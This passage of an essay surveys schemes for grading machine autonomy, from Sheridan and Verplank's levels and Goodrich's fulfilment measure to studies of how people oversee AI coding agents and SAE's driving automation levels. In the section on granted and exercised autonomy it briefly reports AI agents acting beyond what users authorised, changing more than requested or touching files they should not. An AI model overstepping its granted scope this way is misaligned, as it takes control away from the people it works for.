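Grading separate functions is also closer to the scale's original purpose. Johnson and colleagues point out that the title of Sheridan and Verplank's table limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Researchers later applied it to whole systems and teams, and Sheridan remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. The objection that one level cannot describe many functions therefore applies mostly to that later use.

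### Endsley and Kaber's ten allocations

Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) presents another scheme that grades functions. Researchers had traditionally given each task either to the person or to the machine. Intermediate levels were a way to keep operators involved, so they would know what was going on and could step in when necessary.

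Endsley and Kaber use four functions: monitoring the system, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Each is assigned to the human, the computer or both, which makes 81 possible allocations. Their taxonomy includes ten of these, numbered from manual control to full automation.

| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
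| 6, blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7, rigid system | Both | Computer | Human | Computer |

The first drone fits level 7 if its operator can only choose from the software's list, and level 5 if the operator can also mark a vehicle that the software missed. The four-stage model could rate the automation of deciding as low in both cases, whereas this scheme separates them by who controls the options. This partly addresses the complaint about filtering.

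Numbering the rows from 1 to 10 brings back the difficulty that the columns had removed. From level 6 to level 7, the computer gains sole control of generating options but loses its share in selecting one. Neither level gives the computer at least as large a role in every function, so the strict rule does not rank them. Calling level 7, the rigid system, more automated requires judging that generating options matters more than selecting one. The ten rows are a useful list of possible designs, but the columns alone do not justify their order.

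### One yes-or-no answer for each task

In *Coming to Terms*, an article for people who work on helicopters and other vertical-flight aircraft, Newman (2020) would reduce each grade to yes or no. He uses "autonomous" more strictly than Scharre. A machine performs a task autonomously only if nobody supervises it. A supervisor is someone who watches and is able and willing to intervene. He sees what others call partial autonomy as a mixture of supervised and unsupervised tasks. A drone might take off, navigate, avoid other aircraft and land unsupervised in good conditions, but need supervision for something harder.

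This way of counting helps planners estimate how many operators they need, which they can't do from the label "partially autonomous". If each drone needs ten minutes of supervision an hour, one operator can manage at most six drones, and fewer if several need attention at once.

The drawback of a yes-or-no answer is that it groups very different kinds of supervision together. A drone that waits for approval and one that goes ahead unless someone stops it are both under supervision, but only the second will act if its operator is called away. The answer can also change while the drone stays the same, because a flight stops being autonomous when the operator starts paying attention. Newman intends this, since he thinks developers create automation and users grant autonomy. However, a buyer who wants to know what a drone can do alone would need other information.

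### Where one function ends and another begins

Any profile depends on a list of functions, and the boundaries between those functions are often unclear. Suppose the drone's software reports any object it rates as at least 50 percent likely to be a vehicle, and it lists 12. When an engineer raises the threshold to 90 percent, it lists only three. Removing nine objects that the operator would otherwise have considered looks like deciding, but the software does it by classifying them, which is analysis. Analysis can also feed back into information acquisition, as when it leads the software to turn the camera towards a half-hidden shape.

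Two evaluators could therefore give the same drone different profiles unless they first agree where each stage ends. Even so, a profile can reveal a risk that a single level would hide. When analysis is highly automated but decisions are not, evaluators have reason to ask what information the operator was not shown.

The stages might also describe operators' behavior poorly. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes a journal's special issue that opens with Kaber's paper on the presumptions behind such frameworks, about two decades after he helped create one. In their reply, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Their doubt applies to the four-stage model as well as to single levels.

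Functions can also be divided further. The drone's last stage, acting, consists of flying to a vehicle, and flying has all four stages of its own, from measuring the wind to moving the control surfaces. Johnson and colleagues give the example of the DARPA Urban Challenge, a contest for driverless cars in which some of the unsuccessful entries could follow a road but not deal with traffic. They were semi-autonomous at the contest's task but fully autonomous at following an empty road. Almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is small enough. A car that could complete the course might still be far from autonomous at a larger task, such as fetching groceries.

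A manufacturer could exploit this by splitting flying into six functions and listing only one for choosing vehicles, so that six sevenths of the profile would be highly automated. Even an honest list could be unwieldy, since twenty functions with four stages each would need 80 grades, which no buyer would remember. Evaluators can stop dividing a function when the person and the machine share the work in the same way throughout it, or when a finer division would not change anyone's decision. An air force planning its staff may need only three functions, while crash investigators may need dozens.

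Shared work is harder to fit into a profile, however finely evaluators divide the work. Johnson and colleagues note that much teamwork happens simultaneously, whereas Sheridan and Verplank's scheme suggests a sequence of requesting options, getting them, selecting, approving, starting and telling. In the 1978 version of level 6, the computer must inform the person in time to stop it, so the person must follow the computer's work as it happens. Yet the scheme has no separate function for stopping it.

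Johnson and colleagues also distinguish between help that a task requires and help that only improves the result. The drone can search without a warning from its operator that fog is coming, and the operator can choose a vehicle without hearing that the battery is low, but both would work better with the information. A profile that assigns each function to one party cannot record these exchanges, though they think such exchanges often distinguish great teams from good ones. Their design method starts from what people and machines need from each other.

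Endsley and Kaber add "both" as a third choice, which shows that people and machines share a function but not how they share it. Suppose the operator and the software each miss 20 percent of vehicles, and their mistakes are independent. If each searches half the valley, they find 80 percent. If both search all of it and either can report a vehicle, they find 96 percent. If both have to agree before the drone reports one, they find 64 percent but raise fewer false alarms. All three arrangements appear as "both" in the profile, though the difference between them could matter more than whether the drone flies itself.

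## Why a system's autonomy changes with its state

A machine's autonomy can change with its state, meaning the condition of the machine and its surroundings at a given moment. *Autonomy Reconsidered* (Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, 2021) gives the example of an autopilot that can keep an aircraft on its glide path, the sloping line down to the runway, until the weather gets too bad and it disengages. The Defense Science Board had objected that a system with several functions can be at several levels at once. In the autopilot's case, even a single function, steering, has no fixed level.

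Suppose a descent takes ten minutes and the autopilot disengages two minutes before landing. Describing the autopilot as autonomous at steering is accurate for the first eight minutes but wrong for the last two, when it matters most who is flying.

### Ability, permission and attention

Bad weather reduces what an autopilot can do. People can also change what they allow a machine to do while its ability stays the same. Goodrich and colleagues describe a clothes dryer that senses moisture and adjusts its heat accordingly. If its owner chooses a fixed heat, the dryer stops adjusting, although the sensor works as well as before. In Bradshaw and colleagues' terms, bad weather reduces the autopilot's self-sufficiency, and the owner's choice reduces the dryer's self-directedness.

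The human's behavior can also change while the machine's ability and settings stay the same. A pilot may watch the instruments for the first half of a descent and then turn to talk to a colleague. Since Newman counts only unsupervised tasks as autonomous, the autopilot could become autonomous at that moment.

A person can do less without the machine doing more. An autopilot, for example, steers no more than before when the pilot looks away. In *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024) object that many models treat human and robot involvement as shares of a fixed total, so that 90 percent human involvement leaves 10 percent for the robot. They score the two separately. People are heavily involved in running both a remote-controlled robot and a swarm of drones, but the robot would sit idle without them, while the drones do a lot of work towards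 a goal themselves.

### Shifting control on purpose

Some designers plan for these changes. In a system with adjustable autonomy, control passes between the machine and people during operation, depending on the situation. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes Electric Elves, a system that a research group at the University of Southern California used for over six months. Each user had a software assistant called Friday that ordered meals, found presenters and rescheduled meetings.

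Friday's most frequent and most difficult decision was whether its user would be on time for a meeting. The user had this information, but asking would interrupt them, and colleagues might be left waiting if no reply came. Earlier systems typically made one choice, either to decide alone or to hand over the decision and wait. Scerri and colleagues report that this approach failed badly when they tried it with a team.

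An example with invented numbers shows why a sequence can work better. Suppose Friday guesses correctly 70 percent of the time, while the user is always right but replies in time only 60 percent of the time. Friday succeeds 70 percent of the time if it always decides alone, and 60 percent if it always waits for the user's answer. If it asks first and decides alone if no reply comes in time, it succeeds 88 percent of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7).

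Scerri and colleagues call a planned sequence of this kind a transfer-of-control strategy. It can include steps that buy time, such as telling colleagues that the meeting will start late. Friday chose the sequence with the best expected result for the team, taking into account the harm from interruptions, delays and wrong decisions. In experiments, the agent made more decisions itself when the penalty for handing over control increased, even though its ability had not changed.

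Friday chose different plans in different situations, so a single level might describe one plan but not the whole system. The ask-first plan, for example, could be placed at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale because it gives the user a limited time to respond. Some users also wanted to make sure that certain decisions came to them, so the researchers let users forbid or require particular actions. Friday could then adjust its autonomy only within those limits.

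Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026), in *Hedwig*, apply the idea to a coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. They surveyed 21 users of such agents, nearly all experienced programmers, and concluded that programmers do not want a uniform level of control. The same person may want strict oversight of some files and much less of others.

Hedwig scores each action the agent proposes on 13 features, including the size of the change and how often the programmer has approved or rejected similar ones. The score determines whether the agent goes ahead, goes ahead and adds a line for the programmer to inspect later, or stops to ask. After the programmer approves five edits to a minor file, the agent is less likely to stop and ask about the next one, so an edit that needed approval in the first week could go ahead without it in the second.

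In a small test, Hedwig and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each did two programming tasks involving 11 changes to files. Hedwig worked from a record of decisions by an imaginary cautious programmer, and Claude Code worked from written rules describing the same preferences. A language model judged that four of the changes needed a check. Hedwig stopped for all four and for two others, while Claude Code stopped for only two of the four. When the imaginary programmer was permissive and needed no checks, Hedwig still stopped four times and Claude Code never stopped. The test shows that Hedwig can change its level of autonomy in response to a record, but because the programmers were imaginary, it doesn't show whether real ones would like the result.

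Treating approvals as evidence of trust is also risky. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about the permissions they give AI agents. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A tired programmer who clicks "approve" five times could cause Hedwig to stop requesting approval. Hedwig also records how carefully programmers review changes, which may reduce that risk, but the test did not include tired programmers.

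### Behaviour potential, success potential and fulfilment

Goodrich and colleagues propose a way to measure how much a machine's success depends on its state. They describe its environment with five items:

- *S*, the set of possible states
- *I*, the initial states from which the task may start
- *G*, the goal states, in which the machine has succeeded
- *F*, the rule by which one state leads to the next
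- *τ*, the time limit

A trajectory is the series of states that follows from a particular start. A machine's behaviour potential, BP, is the set of all trajectories its program can produce within the time limit, from any possible state. Its success potential, SP, contains only the trajectories that reach a goal state in time. The researchers then define

fulfilment = |SP| / |BP|,

where the vertical bars stand for the size of a set. If a machine can produce 40 trajectories and 30 reach the goal, its fulfilment is 0.75.

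One definition of autonomy is the set of programs (SP) that a machine can carry out on its hardware. Under this definition, the machine's capability is measured by the size of SP, and fulfilment is a measure of how little it needs to rely on others. For example, suppose a thermostat controls an air conditioner and has to bring a room that starts anywhere from −30 to 30 degrees Celsius to a set temperature or below within 20 minutes. If the air conditioner is powerful enough, every trajectory reaches the goal, and fulfilment is 1.

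This helps explain why a thermostat can seem both fully autonomous and hardly autonomous at all. It never needs help, so its fulfilment is as high as possible, but its behaviour potential is small because it can only switch the air conditioner on and off. A rover might have much lower fulfilment but a far larger set of behaviours.

The thermostat's perfect score also depends on the goal. A room at −30 degrees counts as a success because the goal is only that the room not be too warm. If the goal were to keep the room comfortable, the thermostat would often fail when the room starts cold, because it has no heater to switch on.

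The choice of starting states can change a system's fulfilment a lot. Suppose the thermostat is set to 20 degrees and a weaker air conditioner can cool the room by only 5 degrees in 20 minutes. It then succeeds from any start up to 25 degrees, which covers 55 of the 60 degrees in the range, so its fulfilment is about 0.92 if every degree counts equally. If only starts above 20 degrees count, where the thermostat has something to do, its fulfilment is 0.5.

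Goodrich and colleagues recognise that some starting states are unreasonable. In their example, a ground robot dropped from an aeroplane will fail whatever its program. They therefore define a separate "initialized success potential", which contains only successful trajectories that begin in *I*, a set of starting states that someone still has to choose.

### A robot in a grid

The researchers also ran simulations in which a robot had to cross a 17-by-17 grid from one corner to the opposite one. In some places, walls left only narrow passages. At each step the robot tried to move in one of four directions, but with some probability it went in a different one. They used a standard method to compute the best program, given a reward of 2 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 for moving towards a wall. A discount factor made later rewards count for less.

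In one set of 50 runs, the robot moved as intended only 40 percent of the time, the discount factor was 0.9 and the limit was 40 steps. It never reached the goal, so its fulfilment was 0. In another 50 runs, it moved as intended 90 percent of the time, the discount factor was 0.999 and the limit was 60 steps. It reached the goal every time.

The discount factor helps explain the failures. Crossing the grid takes at least 32 steps, so with a factor of 0.9 the reward of 2 is worth less than 0.08 at the start. That was too little to justify the risk of hitting a wall in a narrow passage, so the best program kept the robot in the open area near its starting corner. With a factor of 0.999, the reward is worth about 1.9 at the start.

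The two sets of runs differ in three ways, so they cannot show how much each difference mattered. In further runs with other settings, fulfilment rose when the robot had more time, and it also depended on the program and on how reliably the robot moved. All these runs began in the same corner, so they show how chance and the conditions affected the result from that start, but not how the result would vary with the starting state.

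### When success sets overlap

Goodrich and colleagues give one machine a higher level of autonomy than another only if its success potential includes all of the other's and more. To test the rule, they ran three programs 50 times each in a grid where the robot moved as intended 40 percent of the time. In each trial, all three programs faced approximately the same chance events.

The first program succeeded in every trial where the second did, and in some others, so it had the higher level. The third reached the goal only twice, once when the other two also succeeded and once when they both failed. Because the third succeeded in a trial where the first failed, the first did not rank above it, although the first succeeded far more often.

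The rule gives only a partial order, and Goodrich and colleagues accept that the result may seem counter-intuitive. Comparing fulfilment scores would give a total order, in which, for any two programs, one ranks above the other or they tie. That order would put the first program above the third, but it would not show that the third sometimes succeeds where the first fails. The strict rule keeps that information, but it also means that one lucky run in 50 can prevent two programs from being ranked.

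Goodrich and colleagues' account also departs from the usual meaning of autonomy when people help the robot. They say the robot reaches a higher level if human help lets it succeed in more cases, while the human's own level may fall because helping takes attention from other work. This is useful for judging a team, but if autonomy means performing a task without human input, only the trajectories in which nobody helps should count towards the robot's level.

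### Two robots, by day and by night

A machine's rank can depend on the states it encounters. In a hypothetical example, two delivery robots, A and B, may start a trip from any of ten loading bays, by day or by night, which makes 20 starting states. Each state leads to only one trajectory. Robot A relies on a camera and succeeds from nine bays by day but only one by night. Robot B uses a laser scanner and succeeds from five bays at either time.

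Each robot succeeds from 10 of the 20 states, so each has a fulfilment of 0.5. A succeeds from more bays by day and B from more by night, so neither success set contains the other, and the strict rule does not rank them.

The equal scores result from giving every state the same weight. Goodrich and colleagues allow other ways to measure the size of a set, including probabilities, so an owner could weight each state by how often it occurs. If a share *d* of trips are by day, and trips are spread evenly over the bays, A scores 0.9*d* + 0.1(1 − *d*), or 0.1 + 0.8*d*, while B scores 0.5 for any value of *d*.

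| Share of trips by day | Robot A | Robot B | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.74 | 0.50 | A |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither |
| 20% | 0.26 | 0.50 | B |

If an owner moved most deliveries from day to night, the ranking would reverse even though neither robot had changed. An owner who could afford both would do better to use A by day and B by night. With 80 percent of trips by day, the pair would succeed 82 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for A alone. An owner who had only a single score for each robot could not tell that using both this way would work better.

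The owner can measure the share of trips made by day, unlike the weights in ALFUS, which reflected what a buyer cared about. The owner may still not know next year's share, and people may disagree about whether a failure at night matters more than one by day.

### How people use AI agents

Evidence from AI agents suggests that autonomy also varies widely in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026, uses "autonomy" loosely to mean how far an agent works without human direction and oversight. It treats autonomy as arising from the model, the user and the product together rather than as a fixed property of the model.

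The study has two sources of data. Claude Code provides whole working sessions, but mostly for software work. The interface that other companies use to build on Anthropic's models covers many more kinds of work, but the researchers could examine only single actions there, such as running a program or sending a message. They sampled 998,481 of these actions and had Claude classify them.

One measure was the length of a turn, which begins when Claude Code starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic acknowledges that turn length is a rough measure, because a faster model can do the same work in less time.

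Users gave Claude Code more freedom as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic attributes this to new users checking each action beforehand, while experienced users watch and step in when something goes wrong.

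That explanation is plausible, but the figures do not establish that experienced users watch more closely. A longer turn gives a user more chances to interrupt, so if experienced users' turns contain twice as many actions, those users interrupt slightly less often per action. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed all along from those who gave up earlier. Because Claude Code asks for approval by default, some of the rise may come from users who had just found the setting that changes this.

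When users stop approving an agent's actions but interrupt it more often, it is unclear whether the agent's level on Feng and colleagues' scale has risen or fallen. Giving up approval moves them from approver towards observer, but an observer has only an emergency switch, and these users often interrupt to supply missing information or corrections, as a consultant might.

Human involvement also varied with the complexity of the task. In the data from other companies' agents, people were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. In Claude Code, however, users interrupted more on harder tasks, and Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest. Both findings can be true because a long task can include more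 questions and interruptions even if a smaller share of its steps involves a person.

Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than they exercise. It compares METR's 50 percent time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly five hours, with very long turns in Claude Code, which last about 42 minutes. This is weak evidence, as Anthropic partly admits, because a time horizon measures how long tasks take humans, while a turn's length measures how long the model runs. Anthropic's internal data are more relevant. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic sells these agents, so independent evidence would help.

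### Differences between users and between tasks

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it. A typical prompt led Claude to take about five actions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. The same person can be an expert in one session and a novice in the next, so an agent's autonomy may change with the task even if its user and settings stay the same.

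In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They first asked about autonomy using Feng and colleagues' five user roles, but people in a trial run found the options difficult and slow to interpret. In the final survey, developers rated 11 activities on a five-point scale from close supervision to independent work.

Differences between developers accounted for 27.6 percent of the variation in the autonomy ratings, and differences between activities for only 2.1 percent. Even within a single activity, testing, 53 percent of developers gave their agents a high degree of autonomy, while 12 percent supervised them closely.

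That seems to conflict with the large gap Anthropic found between planning and execution, and with the case for grading each function separately. But a developer could give an agent the same freedom in testing as in writing documentation, and still decide the aims of both. Neither user nor activity explained the remaining 70.3 percent of the variation. Some of it may come from differences in which activities each developer trusts an agent with, and some from measurement error. The survey also relied on self-reports from an unrepresentative sample of developers.

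Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners decided what to let an agent do based on the action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, where the agent was running and how well they knew the agent. They also checked more or less depending on trust, the importance of the task and time pressure. A programmer might let an agent delete files in a test copy of a database but not in the one customers use, and might check less carefully an hour before a deadline.

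### Granted and exercised autonomy

An agent's granted autonomy is what people have allowed it to do, as shown by its settings. Its exercised autonomy is what it does without human involvement. Exercised autonomy can be lower than granted autonomy, for example when Claude Code stops to ask a question although it could have continued. In a sample of its stops, 35 percent were to offer the user a choice between approaches and 11 percent were to get approval or confirmation.

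A system can also act with more autonomy than people authorised, as some AI agents did in 2026. Milder cases seem to be common. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51 percent of developers said they intervened because an agent had changed more than they requested, and 35 percent because it was about to modify files it should not touch.

An agent can do more than it was asked to do without exceeding its permissions. For example, a programmer might give an agent access to a whole folder and ask it to correct one file, and the agent might rewrite six. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent may technically do from what its user intended. An autonomy level based only on the agent's settings would not reflect that difference.

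Approval requests may not ensure that a person looks closely at each action. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions this way.

Pittman makes a similar point about autonomous systems in general. Designers choose a level of autonomy during development, but a system may operate below or above that level, and he considers neither desirable. If he is right, someone has to check the level again when the system is in use.

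### Choosing which states to certify

A machine's autonomy can change with its state, but a designer can still give it a single level by certifying it for its worst state or its usual one. A car uses more fuel uphill than on a flat road, yet buyers can compare fuel consumption figures because manufacturers follow the same test. Autonomy levels could be compared in the same way if everyone knew which states they covered.

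Rating a robot by its worst state makes sense when failures are dangerous. By that standard, robot B ranks higher than robot A, because at night B succeeds from half the bays and A from only one. But the rating depends on which states are listed. If the list includes deep snow that stops both robots, both score 0. If it includes a fall from an aeroplane, every ground robot scores 0. The designer therefore has to leave some states out for the certificate to be useful.

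Certifying a system by its usual state avoids absurd cases but can hide rare and serious failures. If 80 percent of trips are by day, system A gets the better certificate despite failing nine times in ten at night. The certificate also goes out of date when the owner changes the delivery schedule. With AI agents, the usual state can change as users become more experienced.

Either choice works if the certificate lists which states count. Car makers similarly state a driving feature's operational design domain, the conditions in which they designed it to work. Levels can therefore still apply to a system whose states change, but a level is incomplete without a list of states, and two machines' levels are comparable only if their lists match.

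A certificate should also specify what the machine does when it leaves those states. Suppose two autopilots each complete 95 of 100 descents. In the other five, one warns the pilot and hands over control in good time, while the other carries on and misses the runway. Both have a fulfilment of 0.95, because the measure counts both a safe handover and a crash as failures to reach the goal.

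## The driving automation levels as a test

Car makers sort driving features into six levels, from 0, where a person does all the driving, to 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere a person reasonably could. The levels come from J3016, a standard that SAE International, a society of vehicle engineers, first issued in January 2014. They are a good test of the objections to levels because SAE applies them to single features rather than whole cars, and expects engineers to state both a feature's level and its operational design domain, the conditions it is designed to work in.

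The September 2026 edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* keeps the six levels but describes them in plainer words. Level 4, formerly "High Driving Automation", is now automated driving under defined conditions, "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk". SAE warns that these short descriptions are not the definitions. The standard's stated scope has hardly changed since the 2021 edition, which explains the reasoning behind the levels at length.

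### Five questions, six levels

The levels concern what SAE calls the dynamic driving task, which includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what is on it, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing a destination. Automatic emergency braking doesn't count as driving automation, because it acts only for a moment and doesn't change the driver's job.

Five questions settle a feature's level:

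1. Does it steer or control speed continuously? If it does neither, it is at Level 0.
2. Does it do both at once? If it does only one, it is at Level 1.
3. Does it also watch the road and respond to all that happens there? If not, it is at Level 2.
4. Does it also cope by itself when something fails or when it reaches the limits of its design domain? If not, it is at Level 3.
5. Does it work only in certain conditions? If so, it is at Level 4, and otherwise at Level 5.

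| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Coping with failure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

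Coping with failure is a separate ability from driving. A system may drive well in a traffic jam but be unable to handle a crash that blocks its lane. At Level 3 it then alerts the person to take over, and the person can drive around the crash or stop the car. At Levels 4 and 5 the system must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself, which means a stable stop, for example on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on.

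Each row of the table gives the system at least as large a role as the row above it in every column. Endsley and Kaber's ten allocations fail that test at their level 7. SAE's levels pass partly because they use only six of the 24 possible combinations (three answers in the first column and two in each of the others). Many of the unused combinations make little sense, such as a system that handles emergencies without watching the road. But a car might drive itself in all conditions and still need a person when a sensor fails. That car would match no row exactly, although engineers would presumably call it Level 3.

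### Two kinds of scale in one

The first four questions are about what people still have to do, so up to Level 4 the standard is a human-involvement scale. The step from Level 4 to Level 5 belongs to a complexity scale, because a person in the car is a passenger at both levels and only the range of roads, weather and other conditions the car can handle changes.

SAE International acknowledges that its levels mix the system's role with the conditions in which it performs that role. The 2021 edition calls the two "orthogonal", meaning that either can vary without the other, and adds that the taxonomy "collapses these two axes" for simplicity. The drawback is that conditions affect the level only at the top of the scale. A system that parks cars in one garage and a system that drives on every road in a country except in snow are both at Level 4.

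The "unlimited" operation of a Level 5 car covers only the conditions that a typically skilled driver could manage, so the car may pull over and wait during a white-out. It can also stay at Level 5 if its maker confines it to the United States for legal or business reasons. Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, describes Level 5 as very hard to achieve. Waymo's driverless taxis are at Level 4 because they work only in certain areas and conditions, however well they drive there.

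### A level for a feature, not for a car

One car can have features at several levels. In SAE's example, a car has Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and a Level 4 feature that parks the car with nobody inside. The level at any moment is that of the feature in use. SAE recommends against the phrase "automated vehicle" because it makes it sound as if the car itself had a level.

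The SAE levels are a good answer to much of the argument from many functions, which holds that no neutral rule can combine a system's functions into one level. Each level specifies one way of dividing steering, watching the road and handling failures between the driver and the system, so no averaging is needed. For example, anyone who knows that a feature is at Level 2 also knows that the driver is supposed to watch the road.

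The answer works only for the functions that SAE chose, and some of those are very broad. One Level 2 feature may only keep the car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead. Another may also stop at traffic lights, turn at junctions and give way to cyclists. Both are Level 2 if a driver has to supervise them, although the second does far more of the watching and responding. The level shows who is finally responsible for a function, but not how much of the work the driver and the feature each do.

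SAE answers the argument from changing states with the operational design domain, which can include road types, speeds, weather, light and the presence of lane markings. SAE calls a level together with its domain a "usage specification", and says both are needed to describe any feature from Level 1 to Level 4. Features at Levels 3 and 4 must also detect when they are about to leave their domain. A Level 2 feature does not have to, so its driver may have to judge whether the rain has become too heavy for it.

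The domain lists states of the road and the car, but not of the person. In SAE's example, someone falls asleep while a Level 3 feature is driving. That person must still take over when needed, and the feature is still at Level 3, because the levels describe the roles that the manufacturer intended. Similarly, a Level 5 feature does not automatically drop to Level 4 if it encounters a road it cannot drive on. SAE writes that levels are "assigned, rather than measured", and that no set of tests could conclusively verify a level.

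J3016 thus resembles Feng and colleagues' scale for AI agents, and likewise covers self-directedness but not self-sufficiency.

### Forty minutes in one car

The level of driving automation can change quickly during a journey. For example, a car might have a Level 2 feature for motorways and a Level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres an hour.

| Minutes | What happens | Level | What the person has to do |
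|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | The person drives through town | 0 | Everything |
| 5–17 | On the motorway, the car steers and controls its speed | 2 | Watch the road and correct the car |
| 17–28 | Traffic slows, and the person switches on the jam feature and reads | 3 | Be ready to take over |
| 28 | The jam starts to clear, and the car asks the person to take over | 3 | Put the book down, look up and take the wheel |
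| 28–30 | The person drives while traffic speeds up | 0 | Everything |
| 30–36 | The person switches the motorway feature back on | 2 | Watch the road and correct the car |
| 36–40 | The person leaves the motorway and parks | 0 | Everything |

The car spends 11 minutes at Level 0, 18 at Level 2 and 11 at Level 3. Its average level is about 1.7, but it never operates at that level. SAE forbids fractional levels because they would blur the division of roles between the human and the system.

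The feature issues the takeover request at minute 28 because faster traffic would take it outside its domain. A Level 3 feature has to keep driving for at least several seconds after such a request. If the person needs eight seconds to put the book away, check the mirrors and take the wheel, a car moving at 60 kilometres an hour travels about 130 metres in that time. The feature does all the driving until the person takes over and becomes the driver.

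A mechanical fault would be harder to deal with. If part of the suspension broke at minute 22, the jam feature might not detect it and might never ask for help. SAE expects the person to notice such an evident fault and respond. Someone using a Level 3 feature can therefore stop watching the road but must still notice if the car starts to handle strangely.

The change from Level 2 to Level 3 at minute 17 is a single step on the scale, but it affects the person more than any other step on this trip. Reading a minute earlier would have been dangerous because the person still had to watch the road. The dashboard has to make the change obvious, because a person who mistakes Level 2 for Level 3 leaves nobody watching the road.

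### Criticism of Level 3

SAE defines Level 3 by the expectation that a person will respond appropriately to a request to take over. Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan, a co-author of the 1978 ten-level scale, argue in *A Critique of the SAE Conditional Driving Automation Definition* (2019) that people cannot always do so, particularly when time is short, and that the definition should address what happens when they don't. They consider giving the system the authority to act in that case.

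Even a small failure rate would matter. If a commuter gets 500 requests to take over a year and responds in time to 98 percent of them, the car must handle the situation some other way ten times a year. Experiments can show how realistic that rate is, but the way a level is defined cannot reduce it to zero.

SAE partly addresses the problem of a user who doesn't respond. A car with a Level 3 feature may also have a "failure mitigation strategy", which stops the car in its lane and turns on the hazard lights. SAE treats this as something the vehicle does, outside the scope of the levels. Two cars could therefore both have Level 3 features even if only one of them would stop when its user is asleep.

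The boundary between Level 3 and Level 4 can be hard to see from a car's behavior. SAE allows a Level 4 system to reach its minimal risk condition by stopping in its current path. So a Level 3 car whose user ignores a request to take over and a Level 4 car at the edge of its domain could both stop in the middle lane with their lights flashing. Only the Level 3 design relied on a person to prevent this. That difference matters for deciding who was at fault, but much less to the driver behind, who meets a stopped car in either case.

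Inagaki and Sheridan's criticism is a convincing objection to relying on people without a backup, but a less convincing reason to drop Level 3, because manufacturers do build features that drive alone for a while and then need a person to take over. Without Level 3, the scale would have to classify these features as Level 2, which wrongly implies that a person is watching the road, or Level 4, which wrongly implies that nobody has to be ready.

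### A shuttle and a car

SAE notes that Level 4 vehicles have carried passengers around airports for decades. These shuttles follow a fixed course behind barriers that keep other traffic out, and have some protection from the weather. A Level 3 feature that drives in mixed traffic on open roads, in good and bad weather, is technically much harder to build.

The contrast is even greater with a Level 2 system that works on most roads. To use invented figures, suppose a driverless shuttle completes 999 of every 1,000 laps of a two-kilometre loop and stops safely on the other one. Suppose also that a car with a Level 2 system can follow almost any road in the country, but makes a serious mistake about once every 500 kilometres, which its driver has to correct.

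| | Shuttle | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 4 | 2 |
| Where it works | One loop of two kilometres | Most roads |
| Who watches the road | The system | The driver |
| What happens when the system fails | It stops safely | The driver corrects it |

If the mistakes come at random, the car would complete about 98 percent of ten-kilometre trips without a correction, on roads where the shuttle could not travel. By most complexity scales, the car is the more capable machine. It still belongs at the lower level, because the other 2 percent of trips could end in a crash if nobody were watching. The shuttle scores higher on human involvement and the car scores higher on surroundings, so the strict rule ranks neither above the other.

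The numbers 2 and 4 seem to rank the features, but SAE calls the levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers serve only as names. It denies that a higher level implies greater merit or more sophisticated technology, or that the levels will reach the market in order. The shuttle supports that denial. Still, SAE goes too far, because the levels do order features by how much of the driving the design leaves to a person, and SAE itself describes a "step-wise progression through the levels". They form an ordinal scale of human involvement, except that the top step concerns the conditions in which a feature can operate. People go wrong when they read the levels as a scale of capability or safety.

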